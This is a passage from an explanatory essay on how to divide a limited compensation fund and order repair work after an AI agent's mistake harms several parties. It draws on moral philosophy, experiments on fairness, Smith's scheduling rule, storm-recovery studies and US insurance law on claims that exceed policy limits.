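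Dividing a fund is harder when one person suffers a grave loss and many others suffer trivial ones. Suppose an agent's mistake costs 4,000 people $10 each and another person $40,000, and that person loses their home as a result. The fund is $40,000, half of the total claims. Proportional division gives each of the 4,000 people $5 and the other person $20,000. Constrained equal awards gives everyone just under $10, including the person who lost their home. Constrained equal losses gives that person about $39,990 and everyone else less than a cent. It is the only one of the three rules that saves the home, although it looked like the harshest in the three-party example, where it left the freelancer with nothing.

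Philosophers disagree about whether the small losses can be added together and weighed against the large one. John Taurek argued in "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977) that they cannot, because nobody experiences the sum. He applied this even to deaths, and would toss a coin to decide whether to save five people or one. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), Broome agrees that the coin toss is the fair procedure but would save the five anyway, because the greater good outweighs the unfairness.

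T. M. Scanlon takes a position between these in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagines a technician trapped in painful equipment at a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuing the technician would interrupt the broadcast for millions of viewers, and Scanlon thinks we should do it however many are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as the technician's. When the losses on each side are equally serious, he thinks we can favor the side with more people. Alex Voorhoeve's "How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?" (2014) proposes a more general test, which adds claims together but counts only those that are strong enough compared with the strongest claim against them. On this view no number of $10 losses outweighs a lost home, though enough lost cars might.

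Voorhoeve's test is awkward for a fund because whether a claim counts depends on the gravest claim it competes with, so one very serious claim that arrives late could make a thousand moderate ones irrelevant. Broome's approach avoids this, but only by leaving the administrator to judge how much good is needed to outweigh a given unfairness.

Money also differs from rescue in that an administrator can split it. Moving $10 from the person who lost their home to one of the others seems harmless, but after 4,000 such transfers the home is gone. Anyone who compares complaints one pair at a time therefore has to compare people's complaints about the whole division, not about each $10 transfer. In the three-party example, this reasoning would put the freelancer first if the loss meant eviction, even though the clinic and the retailer together lost nine times as much.

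### Should wealth, insurance or carelessness reduce a claim?

The case for counting wealth is that an uncovered loss of $6,000 can ruin the freelancer but barely affect a large retailer. The best reply is that wealth has nothing to do with the wrong, and that society can help poor people more cheaply in other ways. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that income tax redistributes more efficiently than legal rules do. Their argument is strongest for permanent rules that people can plan around. It is weaker for a freelancer who has rent due this month, and an administrator could meet that need with an early minimum payment without examining everyone's finances.

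Insurance is a stronger reason to adjust. If the retailer's insurer has already paid it $60,000, the retailer no longer has an uncovered loss, and the insurer usually takes over its claim. The insurer could then share the fund equally with the freelancer and the clinic, or wait until they have been paid. If it waits, the $40,000 pays both of them in full, and the insurer, which collected premiums for taking this kind of risk, bears the whole shortfall.

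The objection is that this punishes the retailer for buying insurance when the others did not. American courts have traditionally refused to subtract a victim's insurance payments from damages, partly so that the wrongdoer does not profit from them. With a fixed fund, however, the wrongdoer pays the same amount either way, and the savings go to other injured parties. The retailer also still gets the certainty of payment it bought. Premiums might rise a little if insurers always came last, but that seems acceptable if the uninsured claimants are paid in full. The argument applies only to money the insurer has already paid, since a policy that might pay next year doesn't help the retailer now.

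People disagree more about whether a victim's carelessness should reduce its claim. Suppose the clinic ignored warnings to back up its files. The other claimants can fairly say that backups would have made the clinic's claim smaller, and that paying it in full would reduce their own shares. The clinic can answer that it wronged nobody by failing to keep backups, and that the agent still should not have deleted its files. The legal rule of comparative negligence reduces a claim by the victim's percentage of fault, while contributory negligence eliminates the claim if the victim was at all at fault.

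Ordinary people's judgments of fault could therefore affect large sums of money. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases involving generative AI. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide it again among the other three.

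In one case, an AI system deleted business data, and the victim, who had managed a shared server, had ignored two emails recommending backups. Participants assigned the victim 41.2% of the fault on average in the second round. In another case, about a harmful weight-loss plan, they assigned the victim 64.3%. The researchers wrote both cases to make the victim about half responsible, so these figures don't estimate how careless victims usually are. They do show how severely jurors can judge a victim who has ignored advice.

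If the clinic had 41.2% of the fault, its claim would fall from $30,000 to $17,640. Proportional division would then give it about $8,050 instead of $12,000, and the difference would go to the freelancer and the retailer. A legal cutoff would hurt it more, because in some American states a victim with at least half of the fault recovers nothing. In one group of 51 judgments of the data-loss case, 17 put the victim's share between 50% and 70%. Nguyen and colleagues also found that warning participants about such cutoffs rarely moved their answers across the line, so there is little reason to expect jurors to adjust their findings to protect a victim's payment.

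When the AI system was removed from the division, some of the fault that participants had assigned to it also shifted to the victim in 40 of the 97 judgments that had blamed it. Much of this shift was arithmetic, because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. After correcting for that, the victim's share still rose in 13 of 95 judgments. A fund that reduces claims for carelessness should therefore ask how much of the loss the victim could have prevented with reasonable care, not what general percentage of blame the victim deserves, because that percentage may include some of the AI's share.

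### What people choose when they have nothing to gain

Experiments can show which divisions people are likely to accept, but not which division is fair. The clearest result comes from *Fairness in bankruptcy situations* (Cappelen, Luttens and colleagues, 2015), later published as *Fairness in Bankruptcies*. In the study, 109 students at the Norwegian School of Economics earned money by doing short tasks, such as adding numbers, for five imaginary firms. Three of each student's firms then went bankrupt with only enough money to pay 35%, 50% or 65% of what they owed. Other students, who had no stake in the result, acted as arbitrators and divided what was left between two workers at a time.

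The researchers estimated that 85.4% of the arbitrators followed the proportional rule, 11.5% followed constrained equal losses and 3.1% followed constrained equal awards. The statistical model behind these estimates assigns each arbitrator one rule and treats departures from it as noise, and departures were common. Across 426 decisions, arbitrators split the money equally 21.6% of the time, gave the smaller claimant nothing 16% of the time and gave someone more than their claim 11.3% of the time. On average, the smaller claimant had 29.6% of the total claimed and received 33.1% of the money, slightly more than under the proportional rule.

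Support for proportional division also depends on who is claiming. Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti (2009), in *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims*, gave 164 Spanish students claims of 49, 46 and 5 against a fund of 20 and asked them to choose among three rules. The story behind the claims varied, with the same numbers each time.

| Claimants | Equal awards | Proportional | Equal losses |
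|---|---|---|---|
| Depositors in a failed bank | 6% | 89% | 5% |
| Creditors of someone who died | 15% | 75% | 10% |
| Shareholders in a failed bank | 6% | 68% | 26% |
| Sons whose father promised them money | 38% | 61% | 1% |
| Charities that a failed bank had promised to support | 12% | 46% | 42% |

Proportional division came first every time, but its lead over equal losses nearly disappeared for the charities, whose claims reflected their social importance. In a separate experiment by Herrero and colleagues, 300 students played for money in groups of three, in a game that rewarded choosing the same rule as the majority. When the game came with a story about a bank, all three players agreed on proportional division in 55% of the first ten rounds and 89% of the last ten. Proportional division was the middle claimant's best option and nobody's worst, which made it easy to agree on, so this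 agreement is weaker evidence about fairness than it looks.

Bosmans and Schokkaert (2009), in *Equality preference in the claims problem*, tested the effect of context on 548 Belgian and German students. Each student solved nine problems about either the owners of a struggling firm or pensioners whose government could not pay them in full. Of the students given the firm problems, 36% chose proportional division in all nine, compared with 19% of those given the pension problems. The gap was widest when someone's income was at risk. With claims of €500, €2,000 and €3,500 and a fund of €3,000, 15% of students favored a more equal division than the proportional one for the owners, compared with 40% for the pensioners. Many students also moved toward equality as the fund shrank, and they avoided leaving anyone with nothing. Several wrote that they wanted to protect a minimum income.

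These two studies suggest that concern for need can favor either small or large claims. A small pension usually means a low income, so concern for need favors the small claimant. Herrero and colleagues suggest that the equal-losses rule, which favors large claims, suits cases where a larger claim reflects a greater need. With injuries, a larger claim may or may not reflect a greater need. A person with serious burns has a large claim and a great need, while a low-paid worker who misses a month of work has a small claim and may need the money just as badly.

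Hardly any of the claims in these studies resemble injuries. The Norwegian students had earned theirs, and the claimants in the questionnaires had mostly invested money, paid contributions or received promises. Nobody was in pain, and everyone knew exactly how large each claim was. Since support for proportional division fell from 89% to 46% when only the story changed, the 85% from Norway is a poor guide to what people would think fair after an accident. It is better evidence for cases like the freelancer's lost income than for physical harm. Nearly all the participants were also students, many of them in economics or business.

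### What people accept when their own money is at stake

People who think proportional division is fair do not necessarily agree to it. In *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims*, Gächter and Riedl (2004) asked 59 students in Vienna how a neutral arbitrator should divide 2,050 points between two people whose claims added up to 2,490. Other students earned the same claims in a knowledge quiz and then bargained in pairs over the points for real money. If a pair failed to agree within 15 minutes, both got nothing.

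| Claims | Larger claimant's share under the proportional rule | Share judged fair | Share agreed in bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,640 and 850 | 65.9% | 65.2% | 57.3% |
| 1,980 and 510 | 79.5% | 75.4% | 58.5% |

When the researchers described the rules to another group and asked them to rank the rules, most people put proportional division first, including 27 of the 31 who saw the less unequal claims. The bargainers came closer to constrained equal awards. With the more unequal claims, 15 of 22 agreements were closest to a plain equal split, which would give the person with the smaller claim about twice what they claimed. There were only 31 agreements in total, but the pattern is easy to explain. Either person could leave both with nothing, so the two had equal power despite their unequal claims. Claims still mattered somewhat, since every pair in a comparison group without claims split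 the money equally.

Gaertner and colleagues found even less support for proportional division when people had to give money up. They gave the four members of each of 90 groups 5, 10, 15 and 20 euros or pounds, then told each group to return 10 in total. A division needed every member's agreement. Only 79 of 675 proposals were proportional, and only eight groups adopted one. The poorest player rejected proportional offers from others 77% of the time, even though accepting would have cost them just one euro or pound. Having players earn their starting money in a quiz made no significant difference to how often they proposed proportional division.

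Self-interest explains part of this, but the two richest players offered to spare the poorest player entirely in about half of their proposals. They may have thought this was fair or expected a refusal otherwise. Either way, three injured parties who all had to agree on how to split $40,000 would probably pay the freelancer a higher percentage than an impartial arbitrator would.

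## How should repair work be shared out when it takes time?

A fund can pay everyone on the same day and in any amount, but a technician who has to rebuild three damaged systems works on them in some order, and the people whose systems come later keep losing money while they wait. A partial repair may also be worth nothing, whereas a partial payment still has value. A payment of $12,000 covers 40% of the clinic's claim, but the clinic may not be able to use a patient database that is 40% rebuilt.

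Suppose the agent's mistake also knocked out one system at each of the three parties, and only one technician can fix them. The freelancer loses $50 an hour until their system is fixed, and the repair takes one hour. The clinic loses $300 an hour and needs two hours of work. The retailer loses $600 an hour and needs six. These losses come on top of the original claims of $10,000, $30,000 and $60,000.

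### The order that costs least

The standard answer is *Smith's rule*, which Wayne Smith published in 1956. The technician divides each party's hourly loss by the hours their repair takes, and starts with the highest result. The clinic scores 150, the retailer 100 and the freelancer 50, so the technician should help them in that order. The table compares this order with three other plans and shows when each party is running again.

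| Plan | Freelancer | Clinic | Retailer | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's rule | $450 (hour 9) | $600 (hour 2) | $4,800 (hour 8) | $5,850 |
| Shortest job first | $50 (hour 1) | $900 (hour 3) | $5,400 (hour 9) | $6,350 |
| Highest hourly loss first | $450 (hour 9) | $2,400 (hour 8) | $3,600 (hour 6) | $6,450 |
| Every hour split equally | $150 (hour 3) | $1,500 (hour 5) | $5,400 (hour 9) | $7,050 |

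To see why the rule works, take the plan that starts with the retailer and swap the first two jobs. The clinic gets its system back six hours sooner, which saves $1,800. The retailer waits two hours longer, which costs $1,200. The swap therefore saves $600. In general, if w is a party's hourly loss and p is the length of their repair, moving B ahead of A saves w_B × p_A and costs w_A × p_B. That is worth doing whenever

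w_B / p_B > w_A / p_A

Any order that breaks Smith's rule has two neighboring jobs like this, so a swap can improve it.

*Elements of Scheduling* (Lenstra and Shmoys, 2020) sets out the assumptions behind the basic model with one worker. Every job is ready at the start, its length is known and fixed, no job depends on another, and the worker finishes each job before starting the next. Smith's rule also requires losses to grow at a steady rate. A clinic that can work on paper for a day but must then cancel operations loses little at first and a great deal later, so its deadline matters more than its score.

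If part of a repair is useful by itself, the technician should treat that part as a separate job. Suppose two hours of work would restore the retailer's checkout, which accounts for $500 of its $600 hourly loss, and another four hours would restore the rest. The checkout then scores 250 and goes first, followed by the clinic, the freelancer and the remaining retail work. The total loss falls from $5,850 to $3,350, and the technician finishes the freelancer's repair at hour 5 instead of hour 9.

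### Splitting the hours

Nobody gains from splitting every hour equally among the parties, even though it looks fair. Compared with shortest job first, it delays the freelancer and the clinic by two hours each, and the retailer still finishes at hour 9.

Dell'Amico, Carra and Michiardi (2015) proved in *On Fair Size-Based Scheduling* that, however a worker's time is split between jobs, no job finishes later if the worker instead does them one at a time, in the order they would have finished under the split. For example, by the time the second job finishes under a split, the worker has completed the first two jobs and usually spent some time on others. Doing only those two jobs cannot take longer.

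The theorem also gives people who favor proportional division a reason to accept Smith's rule. The closest match to the proportional rule would be to split each hour of repair work in proportion to hourly losses. The clinic would then be running after about 6 hours and 20 minutes, the retailer after 8 and a half hours and the freelancer after 9. Smith's rule finishes the three jobs in the same order, at hours 2, 8 and 9.

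These scores depend on estimates of how long each repair will take. Dell'Amico and colleagues found in simulations of computer jobs that underestimating a long job does the most damage, because the job moves up the queue and then delays the jobs behind it. Overestimating a job has little effect on the others. If the technician thought the retailer's repair would take one hour, it would score 600 and go first, and the total loss would be $6,450. If the technician stopped after an hour, saw that five more were needed and recalculated, the retailer's score would drop to 120, below the clinic's 150. Switching to the clinic would then reduce the total loss to $6,150, as long as the retailer's repair could be paused without losing work.

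Estimates of job length can be quite poor and still be useful. Dell'Amico and colleagues designed a scheduler that lets other jobs run when one takes longer than estimated. It did worse than equal splitting only when job lengths were very uneven and the estimates were almost unrelated to the true lengths (a correlation below 0.15).

### What to do for whoever waits

The freelancer has a reasonable complaint about Smith's rule. Their one-hour repair finishes at hour 9, six hours later than under equal splitting, because their hourly loss is small. The retailer's job could also come last if it took long enough. The wait ends after a single accident, but it may never end if new cases keep arriving. *A Simulator for Data-Intensive Job Scheduling* (2013) describes the same problem in computers that always favor short jobs.

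One remedy is to guarantee that nobody's repair finishes later than it would have under equal splitting. The technician works out when each job would finish if the hours were split equally, then does the jobs one at a time in that order. For the three parties, the order runs from shortest job to longest, which costs $500 more than Smith's rule.

Another option is to keep the order with the lowest total waiting cost and pay whoever waits. In *A characterization of the Shapley value in queueing problems*, Maniquet (2003) derived such payments from the Shapley value, the same average over all orders of joining that produces the random arrival rule. *Tight Guarantees in the Commons* (2024) explains that each person pays half of the waiting cost they impose on everyone they displace. In *Cost sharing in a job scheduling problem*, Mishra and Rangarajan (2005) apply the Shapley value to jobs of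 different lengths.

In the example, the clinic's repair delays the retailer by two hours. This costs the retailer $1,200, so the clinic pays the retailer $600. The clinic also pays the freelancer $50 for the same two hours. The retailer pays the freelancer $150 for a six-hour delay. After these payments, the freelancer has lost $250, the clinic $1,250 and the retailer $4,350.

An alternative method, which *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games* (2024) calls the maximal transfer rule, bases the payment on what people save by going first. If it were extended to jobs of different lengths, the freelancer would receive $450 for a wait that cost $400, which is hard to justify when money is short.

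Both methods were designed for people who have an equal right to a service and haven't wronged each other. After an accident, it would be strange to bill the clinic for a delay that the operator caused. The operator should pay for waiting if it can, which would also give it a reason to choose the cheapest order. If the $40,000 fund is the only money, paying for waiting reduces the other awards, but the clinic and the retailer gain enough from the order to cover this. Compared with equal splitting, Smith's rule saves the clinic $900 and the retailer $600, and costs the freelancer $300. Paying the freelancer $300 would leave nobody worse off than under equal splitting.

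Sometimes the scores are tied. If two clinics each lose $300 an hour and each need two hours of work, one will be running at hour 2 and the other at hour 4, whichever goes first. A lottery gives them equal chances, which is why Broome thinks lotteries are fair. A lottery is also better than splitting the technician's time, which would keep both clinics waiting until hour 4. Taking them in the order they called would favor whichever happened to notice the fault first.

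Repairs that remove a danger to life or health should come first. Smith's rule measures harm in dollars per hour, and a patient whose treatment depends on a missing record may be losing no money. The simplest solution is to put these repairs in an emergency class, do them first, and apply Smith's rule within each class. If the freelancer's system ran a medical device at home, putting it first would raise the total loss by $500, a small price for removing the danger. The emergency class has to stay narrow because everyone would want to be included. A stopgap such as a loaned device or a paper copy of the record can also take someone out of danger before the technician arrives.

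### Repairs that help several people at once

When one repair helps several parties, its score should include all of their hourly losses. Suppose the technician could restore all three systems from a shared backup. Together the three parties lose $950 an hour, so a three-hour restoration would cost $2,850, less than half the cost of the best order of separate repairs. Restoring the backup is the better choice unless it takes more than about 6 hours and 10 minutes, which is slightly longer than the slowest of the separate repairs.

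Sometimes nobody knows whether the backup will work. A failed attempt delays everyone, and the separate repairs still have to follow. An attempt that takes half an hour, as Railway's recovery of the PocketOS database did, costs $475 in waiting and may save $5,850. It is worth trying first if the chance of success is more than about 8%.

Some shared steps, such as regaining access to a locked server, help nobody by themselves but have to come before other repairs. Such a step should be scored together with the work it makes possible, because on its own it would score zero and go last. Suppose the retailer's and freelancer's repairs depend on the server, but the clinic's doesn't. The technician needs one hour for the server, then two hours for the retailer's repair and half an hour for the freelancer's. The server and the retailer's repair together take three hours and end a loss of $600 an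 hour, so they score 200 and go ahead of the clinic's repair, which scores 150. The freelancer's repair comes last.

Finding the best order becomes very hard when there are many such links between jobs. Paes Leme and Shmoys note in *A Simpler Primal-Dual Proof of Lawler's Algorithm* that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody expects a method that is fast in every case, though fast methods exist for some common patterns. For a handful of injured parties, a computer can check every order.

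### How power companies order repairs

Power companies face this problem after every large storm. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of American investor-owned utilities, publishes the usual order of repairs. Crews first repair power plants, then transmission lines, then substations, because everything downstream depends on them. Next come essential services such as hospitals, nursing homes, fire stations and water systems. Crews then go wherever they can reconnect the most customers in the least time, which is close to Smith's rule with every customer's hour counting the same. Repairs to individual homes come last.

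*Heterogeneous recovery guided by policies from large scale power failures* (Afsharinejad, Ji and Wilcox, 2020) examined recovery from 172 storms and other disruptions that cut off power to 9.7 million customers in New York State between 2011 and 2019. Crews first fixed failures that each affected 1,500 or more customers on average and took less than six minutes to restore. In the worse storms, nearly all of these failures were tripped breakers at substations. Resetting a breaker is quick and restores power to many people, so these repairs would score very high under Smith's rule.

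Small failures that waited a long time for repair affected fewer than 10% of customers but made up 85% to 88% of all the downtime. The study appears to add up the length of each failure without multiplying by the number of customers, so these customers didn't necessarily lose more hours in total than everyone else. In a moderate event, they had power again within 24 hours. In the worst storms, this group included between 3,500 and 8,700 customers, and some waited as long as 170 hours. The freelancer's complaint therefore describes a real problem, which gets worse as the damage grows.

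The official order also only partly protects health. EEI's list gives priority to hospitals and nursing homes but doesn't mention people who depend on medical equipment at home. According to *Grid development for energy justice and a just transition*, people with such equipment made up about one in five hospital admissions in the 24 hours after the 2003 New York blackout.

It is less certain whether poorer people wait longer. Ganz, Duan and Ji (2023), in *Socioeconomic vulnerability and differential impact of severe weather-induced power outages*, compared 588 counties across eight hurricanes. They found that outages lasted 6.1% longer, or about 170 minutes, for each ten-percentile-point rise in an index of poverty and related disadvantages, after allowing for wind speed, population and the number of customers cut off. After Hurricane Maria, crews in Puerto Rico gave priority to densely populated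 areas, and the households that got power back first earned almost double what the others did, according to *Satellite-based assessment of electricity restoration efforts in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*.

In *Hurricane power outage burden lands unequally*, Lim, Román-Palacios and colleagues (2026) used satellite images of night lights from 30 hurricanes and found that the clearest inequality was in who initially lost power. Recovery was slower mainly in areas with more mobile homes, crowded housing and households without cars, and the difference was small. None of these studies can separate the effect of repair order from that of other causes, such as older equipment or blocked roads. Repair order may add to the inequality, but changing the order would probably not remove most of it.

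Ganz and colleagues warn that putting vulnerable areas first could make outages longer overall, but at least one simulation is more encouraging. *Multi-agent Modeling of Hazard-Household-Infrastructure Nexus for Equitable Resilience Assessment* (2021) modeled a community like Harris County, Texas. When crews repaired the grid by type of component, 54% of households were in hardship on the worst day. Putting the most populated areas first reduced this to about 47%, and so did putting the most vulnerable areas first, so prioritizing need added little or no hardship overall in this model.

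Smith's rule can account for need, without changing the formula, by giving more weight to each dollar a vulnerable party loses. The freelancer would move ahead of the retailer if each dollar the freelancer lost counted more than double, and ahead of the clinic if each counted more than triple.

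## How does the law divide a fixed sum after a single accident?

The closest legal parallel to the three-party example is a car crash in which a driver with limited insurance and few other assets injures several people. American policies often set one limit for each injured person and another for the whole accident. A 25/50 policy, for example, pays up to $25,000 to any one person and $50,000 in total, however many people the driver injures.

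The insurer's main duty is to the driver who bought the policy, not to the people the driver injured. An insurer that fails in this duty acts in bad faith, and may have to pay an injured person's entire judgment, including the part above the policy limit. When a policy is too small to cover every claim, American courts therefore mostly ask whether the insurer did enough to protect the driver from further lawsuits, and the amount each injured person receives is largely a by-product of how the insurer does that.

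### Whoever settles first

In most states, the insurer may settle claims one at a time until the money is gone, as long as it acts reasonably. The law firm Kennedys calls this the "first to settle" approach in *Not enough slices of the pie*, which lists New York and New Jersey among the states that use it. The Texas Supreme Court decided the leading case, *Texas Farmers Insurance Co. v. Soriano*, in 1994.

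Butler's *Juggling Multiple Claims With Inadequate Limits* (2003) describes a head-on collision that left two families, the Medinas and the Lopezes, with claims against Richard Soriano, who had $20,000 of coverage. His insurer offered the full $20,000 to the Medinas, who had the most severe injuries, and they declined. During jury selection, the insurer settled with the Lopez family for $5,000 and offered the Medinas the remaining $15,000. The Medinas insisted on $20,000, won a judgment of $172,187 against Soriano, and took over his right to sue the insurer. A trial court then ordered the insurer to pay more than $5.5 million.

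The Texas Supreme Court threw out that award. It held that an insurer may accept a reasonable offer from one claimant even if this leaves less, or nothing, for the others. If the insurer had refused the Lopez family's offer so it could save the money for the Medinas, it would have risked a bad-faith claim over the Lopez case instead. The court also thought its rule would encourage people to settle and to bring claims promptly.

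In the three-party example, if the smallest claims settle first and in full, the freelancer gets $10,000, the clinic gets $30,000 and the retailer gets nothing. If the retailer settles first, it can take the whole $40,000.

Serious injuries tend to settle late, so the order of payment isn't entirely a matter of luck. A settlement is final, so a person who settles a back injury claim after a month cannot ask for more if the injury turns out to be permanent. Butler notes that some claimants wait years to see how badly they are hurt. Larger claims also give the two sides more to argue about. According to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's survey of state law, *First Come, First Served*, the delay tends to leave the more seriously injured with nothing when payment follows the order of judgments. The same problem arises when payment follows the order of settlements. It could also arise when an accident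 causes business losses, since a freelancer can add up a week of lost work in an afternoon, while a retailer may need months of sales figures to prove its loss.

An exception applies when a loss obviously exceeds the limit. Nobody then needs to measure the loss exactly, and the insurer may offer the full limit at once, as Soriano's insurer did to the Medinas.

Under New York's first-come rule, large companies can also lose out to claimants who settle earlier. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, federal law capped what the airlines and several other defendants could owe at the limits of their insurance. In 2010, the parties to 18 of the 21 property damage lawsuits settled for $1.2 billion, about 27% of the $4.4 billion those plaintiffs had claimed. The mediator had left out the World Trade Center companies because their position was too far from the defendants'. The companies objected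 that the law had created a limited fund and that they were entitled to a fair share of it. The Second Circuit disagreed in *In Re September 11 Property Damage Litigation* (2011). It held that the first-come rule applied because Congress had capped the defendants' liability but had not created a fund for these plaintiffs to share.

### Whoever wins in court first

A related approach pays people in the order they obtain judgments. The New York Supreme Court's *David v. Bauman* (1960) is the classic defense of this rule. One group of plaintiffs had already won on liability and was waiting for the court to set damages. A second group from the same crash asked the court to delay setting damages until their own case caught up, because the driver they were all suing had no assets beyond a $20,000 policy. The judge refused. Ordinary creditors have always had to race for a debtor's assets, and the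 judge saw no reason to treat accident victims differently unless the legislature said so. The judge also feared that if victims had a right to proportional shares, insurers would refuse to pay anyone until a court had divided the money.

That last worry is a good practical argument, since a freelancer with a simple claim would have to wait until everyone else had proved theirs. But the comparison between accident victims and creditors is less convincing, because a lender chooses whom to lend to and can ask for security in advance, while someone hit by a car can do neither.

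In *Burchfield v. Bevans* (1957), the Tenth Circuit refused to pay judgments in the order they were entered. Seven people had won judgments totaling $65,629 against an insolvent driver with $10,000 of coverage for injuries. The first two in line, Harris and Burchfield, wanted $5,000 each, which would have left nothing for the other five. The court thought it unfair for anyone to take the "first grab out of the common grab bag" just because a clerk had entered one judgment before another. A proportional division pays about 15 cents on the dollar, so Harris would get about $760 instead of $5,000, and the person with the largest judgment, $30,000, would get about $4,570 instead of nothing. Kennedys nevertheless cites the case when it lists Oklahoma as a state that pays the first to win a judgment, and Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer lists Oklahoma the same way.

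The decision still made recovery depend on timing. The insurer had paid the money into court before anyone sued it, and the court said that a claimant who had won a judgment against the insurer before that payment would have collected in full. The seven claimants who shared the money in proportion to their losses had all won judgments against the driver. The trial court had excluded everyone who had not yet done so, including three people whose lawsuits were still pending.

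### In proportion to the loss

When all the claims are before one court, the general rule is proportional division. The Supreme Court of Washington stated this rule in *Allstate Ins. Co. v. Ostenson* (1986), which also shows how much a per-person limit can change the result. Three passengers had claims on a $50,000 fund from underinsured motorist coverage, which pays when the driver at fault has too little insurance. The policy capped each person's payment at $25,000. The parties agreed on the size of each loss and on how to divide the money with and without that limit.

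| Passenger | Loss | Award without the limit | Award with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayme Ostenson | $2,000,000 | $46,000 (2.3%) | $25,000 (1.3%) |
| Barry Buckmaster | $150,000 | $3,500 (2.3%) | $20,000 (13.3%) |
| Jason Ostenson | $30,000 | $500 (1.7%) | $5,000 (16.7%) |

The court applied the limit because the policy was clear and paying the money into court did not change its terms. Jayme Ostenson's award fell by $21,000, of which $16,500 went to Buckmaster and $4,500 to Jason. The limit moved the division much of the way from the proportional rule toward constrained equal awards, which would have paid each passenger $16,667. This shift resulted from a standard term that the insurer wrote to control its own costs, and nobody had argued that the new division was fairer.

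A state can use both proportional and first-come division. According to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, Wisconsin may require proportional shares after a verdict or once the money is in court, but an insurer can still settle with only some claimants before a verdict. The insurer's choice of when to settle can therefore determine which rule applies.

### A duty to try to settle with everyone

Florida courts ask more of the insurer. In 1996, Nicholas Copertino lost control of his car, crossed a median and hit another car. Five teenagers died and seven people, including Copertino, were severely injured. His father's policy covered up to $100,000 per person and $300,000 per accident. Within about two weeks, the insurer had paid $100,000 each to the other driver and the families of two of the teenagers who died. That left nothing for the other claimants, including a 14-year-old girl who became quadriplegic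 in the crash.

In *Farinas v. Florida Farm Bureau General Ins.* (2003), the Florida District Court of Appeal held that a jury should decide whether the insurer had acted in bad faith. Butler's *What Is A "Reasonable" Settlement When There Are Multiple Claimants?* (2003) quotes the three duties the court set out. The insurer had to investigate all the claims, try to settle as many as possible within the policy limit, and avoid settling with selected claimants in a way that needlessly exposed the driver to large judgments. It could still leave some claimants out if that was reasonable. Butler calculates that an equal split would have given each of the eleven claimants just over $27,000, but complains that the decision gave insurers no way to know in advance whether such a split would count as reasonable.

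The second and third duties can conflict. In the three-party example, paying the freelancer and the clinic in full settles two claims but leaves the operator owing the retailer $60,000. If the retailer would accept $40,000 as full settlement, paying the retailer settles one claim but leaves the operator owing the other two $40,000 in total. The operator benefits most from paying whoever gives up the most dollars of claim for each dollar paid. Indiana has adopted a similar standard from the Restatement, an influential summary of American law. PSRB's *Indiana Adopts Restatement to Address Insurer Safe Harbor for Insufficient Policy Limits* (2026) reports that the insurer must make a good-faith effort to settle in a way that "minimizes the insured's overall exposure."

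Reducing the operator's exposure is a poor guide to fairness among the injured. A freelancer with rent due might offer to settle a $10,000 claim for $4,000, and an insurer with that aim should accept. The freelancer would be paid early but get less because they were desperate.

Trying to settle with everyone also gives each claimant a reason to refuse. Hinshaw's *Factors Relevant to Resolution of Multiple Claims in Excess of Limits* describes a settlement conference over a $20,000 policy. Seven injured people agreed to give $10,000 to the estate of a person who had died and split the rest among themselves. The estate's representative refused, won a $4 million judgment against the driver, and sued the insurer for taking too long to settle. A successful bad-faith suit can be worth hundreds of times a claimant's share of the policy, so some claimants do better if negotiations fail. In the experiments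 that required unanimous agreement on a division, participants could not gain this way by refusing.

Insurers can also be held liable for waiting to settle. In a 1969 Florida case that Butler describes, *Liberty Mutual v. Davis*, five of seven injured people offered to settle for the entire $20,000 policy. The insurer declined because the other two would have been left with only the driver's own money to claim. Two of the five later won $48,500, and the insurer had to pay the part above the limit.

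### Paying the money into court

The insurer can use *interpleader*, which means paying the full limit into court and naming all the known claimants as parties. The claimants then argue over how to divide the money, and a judge or jury decides. In Arizona, an insurer that does this promptly and keeps defending its customer against the remaining claims is safe from a bad-faith suit over how it managed the limit, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer.

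Florida did not allow interpleader in these cases when the court decided *Farinas*, but the legislature changed this in 2023. Under the Florida Statutes' *Civil remedy* (2025), an insurer that learns of competing claims that may exceed the policy limit can, within 90 days, file an interpleader action or put the whole limit before an arbitrator it and the claimants have agreed on. If it does either, it is not liable beyond the limit for failing to pay some claimants, and each claimant gets a proportional share. The arbitrator must also consider each claimant's own fault and what they would probably have won at trial.

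Some lawyers warn against interpleader because it protects the insurer but not necessarily the driver. Faegre Drinker's *Property & Casualty Insurers* (2024) quotes a California handbook that calls using interpleader "arguably a dereliction" of the insurer's duty, since the driver still owes whatever the fund doesn't cover. An insurer that negotiates can insist that claimants give up the rest of their claims in return for payment. Florida's arbitration option requires claimants to do this, but its interpleader option does not.

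This is usually an advantage of interpleader for the injured. The clinic could take $12,000 from the court and still pursue the operator for the other $18,000. That right is worth little if the operator has no other assets, but the clinic loses nothing by keeping it. The main drawback for claimants is delay, because a court cannot calculate proportional shares until it knows the size of every claim.

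Insurers can also easily miss Florida's 90-day deadline. Wilkins (2026), in *Southern District of Florida Finds Insurer Did Not Comply With 90-Day Deadline*, describes a crash in April 2024 that killed a woman and her son and severely injured three other people. In September, the insurer warned its customers that the claims might exceed their coverage, which was $2 million according to Cozen O'Connor's *Florida Federal Court Holds Insurer Did Not Timely File Interpleader*. The insurer filed for interpleader 160 days later, arguing that it had not yet received competing demands when it sent the warning. The court held that the warning proved the insurer knew enough, and dismissed the case. Proportional division under this statute therefore depends on the insurer acting in time, which the claimants cannot force it to do.

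### Funds with rules written in advance

Shipping, oil transport and nuclear power can cause accidents large enough to bankrupt the company responsible. Governments have therefore agreed in advance on how much money will be available and how to divide it. Their rules give more weight than insurance law does to fairness among the injured and to the interests of people who claim late.

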